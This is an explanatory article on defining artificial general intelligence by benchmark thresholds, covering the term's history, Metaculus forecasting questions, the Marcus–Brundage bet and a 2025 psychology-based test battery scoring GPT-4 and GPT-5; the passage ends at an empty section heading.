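# Defining artificial general intelligence by benchmark scores, and the case against it

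## What AGI means and why people define it by test scores

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad, human-level ability. Researchers use the term to distinguish such a system from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, but the people who build, study and invest in AI have never agreed on how broad its ability must be or which humans it should be compared with.

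Breadth and level of ability can vary separately. As Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Other researchers reserve the term for a system that matches people across the whole range of mental abilities. In everyday talk, people often use it to mean artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, which most researchers treat as a separate milestone.

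### Where the term came from

Two people independently coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that were at least as complex and fast as the human brain, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could do the work of a human mind "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Gubrud's examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such a system had to be able to replace a human brain in this work, but it did not have to resemble one or be conscious.

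Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, quotes his definition but leaves out the words "industrial or military". The shortened version reads more like a remark about minds in general than the original does.

The second coinage is the one that spread. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities. According to Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date this to 2001.) Goertzel preferred it to "strong AI", partly because the opposite, "weak AI", seemed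 disrespectful to people who had built a good chess program, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new name was also linked to mental testing from the start, because it echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Goertzel still had reservations, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has an entirely clear idea of what intelligence is. Legg later co-wrote a paper that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

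The book described AGI as AI systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were built. Gubrud's definition, which is based on the work a machine could take over, has no such requirement to learn. Much of the later argument is about whether to define AGI by the work a machine can do or, at least in part, by what it can learn.

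### What an operational definition is for

In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, a survey of the debate for Fortune magazine, Kahn (2026) points out that the book's wording doesn't specify how much self-understanding is a "reasonable degree", or which problems and contexts count. Two careful people could therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

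An operational definition removes that freedom by specifying what to measure, how to measure it, and what result counts. For example, if a fever is defined as a body temperature of 38°C or more, two nurses with working thermometers will agree on whether a patient has one, whatever they believe a fever really is.

AI has had a definition of this kind since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing set aside the question of what intelligence is and proposed a game instead. A judge reads a typed conversation between a person and a machine, and the machine succeeds if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Kahn recalls that in 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman passed a live competition based on Turing's game while lacking most human mental skills. The result was clear, but few people took it to mean that the chatbot was intelligent.

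Forecasters have the clearest need for operational definitions. Suppose one person predicts "AGI by 2030" and another bets against it. In 2030, the best system passes every professional exam but cannot run a corner shop for a month without losing money. Both people can claim to have won, and no fact about the system will settle the bet, because they never agreed on what would count as AGI.

The definition of AGI also affects forecasts of when it will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. People might use "AGI" to mean either one. Sarma and colleagues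 add that even people with similar training who look at the same data and use the same definition often reach very different conclusions.

For companies, the definition of AGI can be a contract term. When Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2019, the agreement covered the technology OpenAI developed up to AGI but not AGI itself. According to reports at the time, OpenAI's own board would decide when that point had come. The 2023 agreement, according to reporting that Kahn cites, defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that in April 2026 they gave up on the idea and wrote in calendar dates instead. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032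 whether or not anyone announces AGI.

Lawmakers face the same problem, and a law is harder to renegotiate. If a statute imposed duties on whoever builds AGI, a regulator or court would have to decide whether a particular system qualified, and the developer would have a strong incentive to dispute that it did. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, treats this as a test of whether a definition is fit for public use and states the minimum requirement: "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" fails this requirement because it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. It also matters who specifies them, since a company could choose tasks that ensure its own product qualifies.

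### The vocabulary of benchmarks

People who want a procedure for identifying AGI naturally turn to test scores. AI developers were already using tests to compare their models, and a test produces a score within days, whereas evidence of AI's effect on employment takes years to gather and economists then argue over it. DeepMind's researchers explained in an earlier paper, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), that they wanted a "common language to compare models, assess risks, and measure progress".

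The usual test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems on which developers compare their systems. The most common score is *accuracy*, the share of tasks that a system gets right, so a system that solves 45 problems out of 50 has an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy alone doesn't show which tasks a system fails. Of two systems that score 90%, one may make scattered mistakes while the other fails every geometry problem. Developers often publish the total without a breakdown, and researchers criticise this practice in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

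Under a threshold definition, a system counts as AGI once it reaches stated scores, called *thresholds*, on stated tests. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage used a similar cutoff when they listed ten very different tasks and proposed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the Tier 4 section of FrontierMath, so a better model could score at most 2.4 points higher. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

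A high score can also mislead if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the data the system learned from. This is called *contamination*. A model that has read a web page of last year's exam questions with the answers can do well on that exam from memory, and outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened. Science News reports that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to the test data while it was building an earlier model, o3, so this access may have contributed to o3's good result. The standard protection is a *private test set*, a group of tasks that the organisers keep from the public so that developers cannot train on them. For example, a contest might hold back a hundred puzzles, run every entry on its own computers and publish only the scores. Burnell and colleagues recommend private tests for any measurement of AGI, since many of the best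 existing benchmarks are fully public.

All these precautions are meant to protect evidence of *generalization*, which means success on tasks that differ from those a system was trained on. A program trained to add four-digit numbers has generalized a little if it can also add ten-digit ones. Language models have generalized more strikingly. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, on the grounds that models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The question of how different a new task must be for success on it to be impressive is still open, and it applies to every benchmark.

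### Three families of definition

There are dozens of proposed definitions of AGI, but most measure one of three things: performance on tests, economic work done, or efficiency of learning. Aguilera Briones divides them more finely into five families, plus a group of sceptics who refuse to set any threshold. Three of the five families judge a system in some way by how well it performs on a range of tasks.

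Test-based definitions of AGI compare a system's scores with a threshold, usually taken from human results. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, sets the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and adapts tests that psychologists designed for people. This approach is attractive because anyone with the tests can check the result. However, whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on which tests are included and who chooses them.

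Economic definitions of AGI are based on whether a system can do people's jobs. Gubrud's was an early one, and the best known is in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". Some versions are much looser. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, when AI would be able to start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved, but Kahn notes that few researchers accept that yardstick. Economic definitions measure something that matters to society. But as Aguilera Briones observes, a machine may displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching that worker's mind.

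Some definitions measure how much practice a system needs to learn something new, rather than what it can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet gave the standard version in 2019, defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that this approach is more practical because speed of adaptation is a single clear quantity, while a performance-based definition seems to require an ever-growing list of benchmarks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, applies a similar standard in Musser's article, saying that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first.

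The same system can qualify as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a company trains a model, Kestrel, on every textbook and exam paper it can find. Kestrel scores 94% on a broad set of tests in law, medicine, mathematics and history, above the agreed threshold of 90%, so it is AGI under a definition based on test performance. Employers then try it in 500 occupations and find that it can do the whole job, to a human standard and at lower cost, in 150 of them. It is therefore not AGI under an economic definition that requires most occupations. Researchers also teach it a new board game. People play the game well after ten rounds, but Kestrel needs 20,000, so it falls far short under a definition based on learning efficiency.

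If the company then spends three years collecting records from another 300 occupations and training Kestrel on each, Kestrel can do 450 of the 500 jobs and now meets the economic definition of AGI. It still needs 20,000 rounds to learn the next board game, so it still doesn't meet the definition based on learning.

Aguilera Briones did a comparable exercise on real systems, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under a definition that let the claimant choose the tasks. It failed under a definition that required adult-level results across the full range of mental abilities, and under one that measured learning. There was too little evidence about jobs to judge the claim under the economic definition. Newer systems have since surpassed the scores used in the exercise,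 but it still shows that even two definitions based on performance can lead to different conclusions about the same machine.

Supporters of threshold definitions argue that a system with high enough scores on broad enough tests has shown general intelligence in the only sense anyone can check. Critics argue that these scores measure what a system can already do, whereas general intelligence is the ability to learn new things from little experience.

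## Forecasting questions and bets that settle AGI by test results

Many forecasters use test results to settle whether a prediction about AGI has come true. The best-known examples are on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions about future events into one estimate. Two of its questions, one about "weakly general" AI and one about general AI, have been open since 2020, and each has drawn at least 1,800 forecasters. Both have *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that determine how a forecasting question or bet is settled.

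### The "weakly general" AI question

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when someone will publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions. Experts disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, and Metaculus hoped that a more specific question would "tighten these probability intervals considerably". A typical college-educated person should find all four conditions easy. The system must:

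- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award that nobody ever won;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
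- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed. He credited OpenAI's GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. A strict reading of the tests' requirements would give a lower count.

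A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". A reader knows that "it" refers to the trophy, and that if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The designers expected such puzzles to require common sense. GPT-3 scored below 80% on WinoGrande, the large collection that Metaculus gives as an example, so Mollick's date is probably too early. Later models have passed 90%.

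GPT-4 meets the score requirement, since OpenAI reported 700 out of 800 on the SAT math section, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. The question also limits the system to ten SAT exams in its training data, to ensure that it has learned mathematics in general rather than this particular exam. Metaculus allows training on other mathematics problems as long as they are arguably distinct from SAT exams. Training data drawn from much of the public web very likely includes more than ten SAT exams, but developers rarely disclose what is in their data, so nobody outside the companies can check.

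The Turing test criterion depends on what the judges do. The experiment behind the GPT-4.5 claim used five-minute conversations. Metaculus' administrators have pointed out that judges in past Loebner contests asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions, which suggests the judges were trying to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 essay, argues that this criterion is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed exam, a judge can notice a weakness and keep pressing on it.

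Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s platform game in which the player climbs ladders, dodges skulls and collects keys. It became notorious among AI researchers because points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback. The 100-hour limit on practice makes the criterion much harder. An Atari console produces 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of the 200 million that researchers commonly allow for learning an Atari game. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets an even tighter limit of 30 minutes.

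These limits on exams and playing time add a measure of learning efficiency to what is otherwise a list of scores. A system that needed a million hours of play to explore the 24 rooms would fail, even though it ended up with the same skill as a system that passed. But the Atari limit is incomplete because it counts only hours of play. A language model may have read dozens of walkthroughs before its first attempt, which gives it a large head start over a person who has never seen the game.

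Metaculus also requires the system to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and name the objects on the screen while it plays the Atari game. This rule stops a developer from passing off four specialised programs as one. One trader in Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against weak AGI because of the Atari game and the "unified" rule.

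### The general AI question

Matthew Barnett, who researches AI timelines, wrote the more demanding question seven months later. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) also sets four criteria, but only "at least some humans" have to be able to meet them. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* gives the current wording, as of March 2026.

The Turing test in Barnett's question lasts two hours, and the participants can send each other images and audio as well as text. The organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and to try to expose the machine. One success is enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test was well designed. Five-minute conversations with GPT-4.5 are weak evidence of whether a system could last two hours. A commercial chatbot also has a handicap unrelated to its intelligence, because a judge can ask for something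 that the company's rules forbid, and the refusal will reveal that it is a machine.

The robotics criterion requires the system, once it has suitable robot hands, to follow instructions written for people and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. Again, one demonstration is enough. Barnett's question was still open in early December 2026, and the most likely reasons are the robotics and two-hour conversation requirements.

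AI has met the criterion on general knowledge, which requires an average accuracy of at least 90% on MMLU, a set of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. OpenAI's o1 model exceeded that score in 2024. Barnett's original wording also required at least 75% in every subject, so that a system could not offset weakness in one field with strength in another, but by March 2026 the criterion required only the average.

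The last criterion is a score of at least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts, and the program must pass every check. Developers now report results on harder programming tests and seldom mention APPS, so a system could have reached 90% without anyone recording it.

None of Barnett's four criteria limits training data or practice. A developer could train a robot on thousands of model cars and a language model on every published programming exercise, and the results would still count. The "weakly general" question is stricter in this one respect.

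Barnett's question can resolve in three ways, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies its criteria. One is a credible statement from a developer that an existing system can meet the criteria, so the question could resolve before any outsider has seen a robot build the car.

### How the forecasts moved

In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in about 2050. Their estimate later fell to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The table shows Metaculus' median estimates since then, where records exist.

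| When forecasters were asked | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | 4 April 2030 |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | |
| Mid-October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 24 December 2025 | | May 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Around June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
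| Early December 2026 | | 15 April 2030 |

The estimate for weakly general AI moved later through most of this period, partly because early dates passed without a qualifying system. In February 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that one would arrive by some point in 2025. Their median was 2026 and their 75% point was 2029. Once that point in 2025 had passed, the median would have moved to the old 62.5% point (the lost 25% plus half of the remaining 75%), between 2026 and 2029, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

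This arithmetic cannot explain the estimates for general AI. Metaculus put the 25% point for that question in October 2026, so none of the early dates had passed when the median moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. Forecasters became more cautious, then changed their minds again. By early December 2026, the Metaculus estimate was 15 April 2030, eleven days later than the February 2025 estimate.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that AI researchers, the general public and forecasters with excellent records had all expected slower progress. Forecasters can therefore underestimate AI in general and still be right to expect a long wait before it passes a particular robotics or Atari test.

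The estimates are also very uncertain. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus put the middle half of the probability for the arrival of general AI between March 2028 and October 2036.

### Staying open too long and resolving too soon

Both Metaculus questions require a system to meet every criterion, so each resolves on the date the last criterion is met. If AI passed three tests in 2023 and the fourth in 2031, the answer would be 2031, even if the fourth test had become trivial by then. Adding criteria also lowers the chance of success by any given date. If four independent criteria each have a 90% chance of being met by 2028, the chance that all four are met by then is 66%.

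The last criterion to be met may also be the one that nobody is trying to meet. A company gains little from showing that its best model can explore a forty-year-old Atari game within 100 hours, and it would have to connect the model to the game and count the hours. An unmet criterion can therefore mean either that AI cannot do the task or that no developer has tried to demonstrate it. The question's text doesn't distinguish between the two.

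This also affects other forecasts, such as the Metaculus question on how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median answer was 28.1 months in the second half of 2026. If the Atari game is the last criterion to be met, the start of that count depends on when somebody tests an AI on the game.

A question can also resolve even if few people believe that AGI has arrived. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities for itself, might satisfy all of Barnett's criteria. Success at four tasks doesn't guarantee success at a fifth. Traders put the chance that the question was too weak at 76%, but there were very few of them, so the number is weak evidence.

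Defenders of the questions reply that the tasks were chosen to be different from one another. A program built for Atari games cannot hold a conversation, and a chatbot built in 2020 could not see a screen. If one unified system can do all four tasks without special training, it can probably do many other things as well. This reply is strongest when developers are not training for the four tasks. If a company does train for them, the "unified" rule still prevents it from combining separate programs, but a single model with extra training on each task would pass.

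### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, tried a different design. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
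2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the quality of those in the New York Times, without made-up facts.
4. Pick up the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
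6. Reliably produce bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or from talking to a non-expert.
7. Write fiction and non-fiction books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, under the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize, under the same condition.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written for people into a form that a computer can check.

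Both men would take eight passes as strong evidence of generality. Because an AI can fail two tasks and still meet that threshold, one odd task can't prevent a positive result, as the Atari game can on Metaculus. They also left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

Because some tasks may go unattempted, the criterion in the bet is whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest a budget of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task within that budget, on the grounds that people also study before they write a screenplay, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, decides.

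The budget limits learning as well as spending, since a system that needed years of special preparation for each task would exceed it. The video game task has its own time limit, and the films, novels and games must be new, so the system cannot have memorised them. The bet is therefore closer to a test of learning than Barnett's question is.

Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus' choice if AI manages fewer than eight tasks, and Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it manages eight or more. At those stakes, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

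The tasks vary widely in difficulty. The bettors describe four as within the reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring experts, and four as at the limit of what the most capable people can do. A system that passed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the hardest to reach the required eight. Forrester, a business consultancy, objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The accusation is weak, because the list has been public since 2024 and Brundage, who is optimistic about AI, accepted it. The objection about difficulty is stronger. Hardly any human being could pass eight of the ten tasks, so failing the bet doesn't show that a system falls short of human-level ability.

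*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated forecasts, records Marcus' prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus judged that this prediction had come true and that perhaps none of the tasks had been solved. On 3 September 2026, the day ARC Prize published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. These are the assessments of one of the two bettors, and the judges have not yet ruled.

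The evidence on some tasks is stronger than a count of zero suggests. Later in September, AGI Society described a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, one of its internal models generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then converted it into a form that a computer could check. Task 10 involves this kind of conversion, but an amendment to the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proof could also count toward task 9 if it is correct and the judges accept a mathematical result as a Nobel-quality scientific discovery.

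Results on video games are mixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra could work out unfamiliar puzzle games, usually in fewer moves than a typical person. Commercial games are longer and more complicated. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, a game that children complete, in May 2026, and it took about 112,000 steps. The research group Epoch AI gave three models that preceded Astra the rulebook of Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative card game, and had them play up to 30 times while taking notes. Their scores did not improve with practice and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. Task 4 requires mastery of "almost any" new game, so one good set of results cannot show that a model has passed it.

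### Thresholds as a forecasting tool

The main advantage of a threshold is that others can check whether a forecast was right, which they can't do with a vague claim that AGI is a long way off. Todd could show that forecasters had expected progress to be too slow only because they had attached dates to specific achievements. Barnett and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, made a similarly specific forecast when they offered even odds that no more than one of a list of events would happen before 2026. One of the events was a score above 80% on every MMLU subject. At one point, traders in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning.

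Published criteria also make it harder for a company to pick the tests that its new model happens to pass, or for a sceptic to add a requirement once a model has passed the old ones. The rules do still change a little. Metaculus has dropped the 75% minimum for each MMLU subject, and Marcus and Brundage softened the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it.

The main weakness is that the tests are proxies chosen years before the result. In 2020, Winograd schemas seemed to require common sense, and a high MMLU score seemed to require the knowledge of many experts. AI systems then passed both tests while still failing at ordinary jobs. Precise wording can also lead forecasters to study the small print instead of the real subject. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw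 you over by gaming resolution criteria".

Experts could instead judge whether a system is general, but this brings back the disagreement that thresholds were meant to remove. In the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025, a commenter refused to bet because the answer depended on agreement among industry experts, whom the commenter considered biased. Marcus and Brundage accept some of that risk by giving their judges broad discretion. Their judges can ignore a technicality that would bind Metaculus, but two reasonable panels could disagree about whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

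A fixed test is also easy to train for, because developers know exactly which 24 rooms a system must explore and which MMLU questions it must answer. The film and novel tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet are harder to prepare for because the judges can apply the same standard to new material, such as a film that came out the week before.

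## The 2025 proposal to score AI on a battery of human cognitive tests

Metaculus and the two bettors each picked a handful of tasks that they hoped would together require general ability. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and 32 co-authors took their list from psychology instead. *A Definition of AGI* divides the mental abilities of a well-educated adult into ten parts and allots ten points to each, so the total is a percentage. A system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI under this definition. The co-authors include Gary Marcus, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities on which the ten parts are based.

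### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For example, a child with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) traces the study of this pattern to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained it.

Psychologists use factor analysis to find groups of tests that are closely correlated. They give many tests to many people, calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and look for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would produce those correlations. Suppose 1,000 people take three tests about words and three about shapes. The word tests correlate at 0.7 with one another, and so do the shape tests, but each word test correlates at only 0.3 with each shape test. Two factors,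 one for words and one for shapes, then describe the results better than a single factor does. The 0.3 correlation between word and shape tests suggests that all six tests also have something in common.

Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory combines over a century of such studies into a three-level hierarchy. The top level is *g*, the second is broad abilities, such as memory and visual processing, and the third is narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of digits. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones in a version that McGrew published. Almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory to some degree, although some psychologists criticize it.

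Hendrycks and colleagues merged some of the broad abilities, split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and left out smell, touch and most bodily movement, because they wanted to measure a mind and not its sensors or limbs. Starting from an established theory has a practical advantage because, as Aguilera Briones points out, a company cannot look at its model's results and then drop the abilities where the model did badly without openly announcing a revision. But only the list of abilities comes from psychology; Hendrycks and colleagues chose the AI versions of the tests and the points for each.

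### How a system earns points

Each ability's ten points are split among several narrower skills, many with a stated test. In general knowledge, common sense is worth two points, with no partial credit. To earn them, a system must score above 85% on PIQA, a benchmark about how everyday objects behave, and above 80% on the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, a benchmark about right and wrong. The system may not use a search engine or other tools.

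Science is also worth two points and is tested with Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. The top grade is 5, which often puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who sit the exam. A system earns one point for a 5 in chemistry, one for a 5 in biology, and one for a 5 on both physics exams, up to a maximum of two. A system that knows no chemistry can therefore get full marks for science. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this cap to test for a fair knowledge of science, not mastery of every subject. History and social science work the same way.

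The thresholds elsewhere vary a good deal in difficulty:

- Above 85% on WinoGrande earns one point for reading. Metaculus made the same kind of puzzle one of its four conditions for weakly general AI.
- A grade of 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an American exam for graduate school, earns three points for writing.
- Above 90% on the algebra problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, earns two points.
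- A rate of false answers below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, earns four points for memory retrieval. The system may not search for the answers.
- For each of ten speed tests, a system earns a point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Time that it spends "thinking" counts against it.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to guard against contamination by rewording questions or substituting similar ones. A system earns the point for scoring 5 on an Advanced Placement exam only if it also passes checks for memorisation.

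### How the battery tests new problems

The part of the battery that bears most directly on the critics' objection to test scores is on-the-spot reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as solving new problems that learned habits alone cannot solve. It has five components:

- *Deduction* (2 points) requires 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a benchmark of logic puzzles. That is the human level.
- *Induction* (4 points) uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person sees a grid of patterns with one missing and works out which piece completes it.
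- *Theory of mind* (2 points) requires human-level accuracy on two benchmarks about what other people know and believe. In one example, a shopper picks up a tin of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, and the system has to judge whether she is likely to know.
- *Planning* (1 point) requires 90% on two benchmarks, one of which includes planning trips around fixed flights and appointments.
- *Adaptation* (1 point) uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards by a rule that nobody states, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. A system earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors.

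For the matrices, Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private test sets and compare the system's results with those of a human population. A result in the bottom half earns no points, a result between the 50th and 90th percentiles earns one point, and a higher result earns two. They score the verbal and visual versions of the puzzles separately, for a maximum of four points. ARC-AGI, François Chollet's series of puzzle benchmarks, tests a related ability.

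GPT-5 earned all five points for deduction, theory of mind and planning, which are tested with published datasets. It earned only two of five for induction and adaptation, which require a system to discover a rule, either in puzzles from a private set or by trial and error. Critics would predict this pattern, but five points are too few to prove much. Poor vision may also explain part of the gap, since half of the induction points depend on pictures and GPT-5 earned no points for visual reasoning.

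Critics consider learning from feedback the skill central to general intelligence, but its purest test, the card-sorting game, is worth one point in a hundred. Aguilera Briones similarly observes that the framework as a whole gets its breadth from covering many domains and does not require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. The ten points for long-term memory storage partly make up for this, because a system can earn them only by learning something new and retaining it.

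### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
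| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 did best on the abilities that a model can learn from large amounts of text. It scored no higher than GPT-4 on speed, partly because it was slow with images and sound. It also scored no higher on memory retrieval, because both models often stated falsehoods as facts.

The zero for long-term memory storage comes from tests that a person would find familiar. A tester gives the system a phone number, tells it a 3,000-word story or teaches it an invented cipher. After the system has gone through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session and asks about the earlier material. The new session matters because a language model can refer back to anything in its *context window*, the text it can take in at once, but doing so uses working memory. Once the session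 ends, the text is gone, and the conversation has changed nothing in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to amnesia.

In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores. Nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model, so GPT-5's 57% is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

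### Tasks instead of datasets

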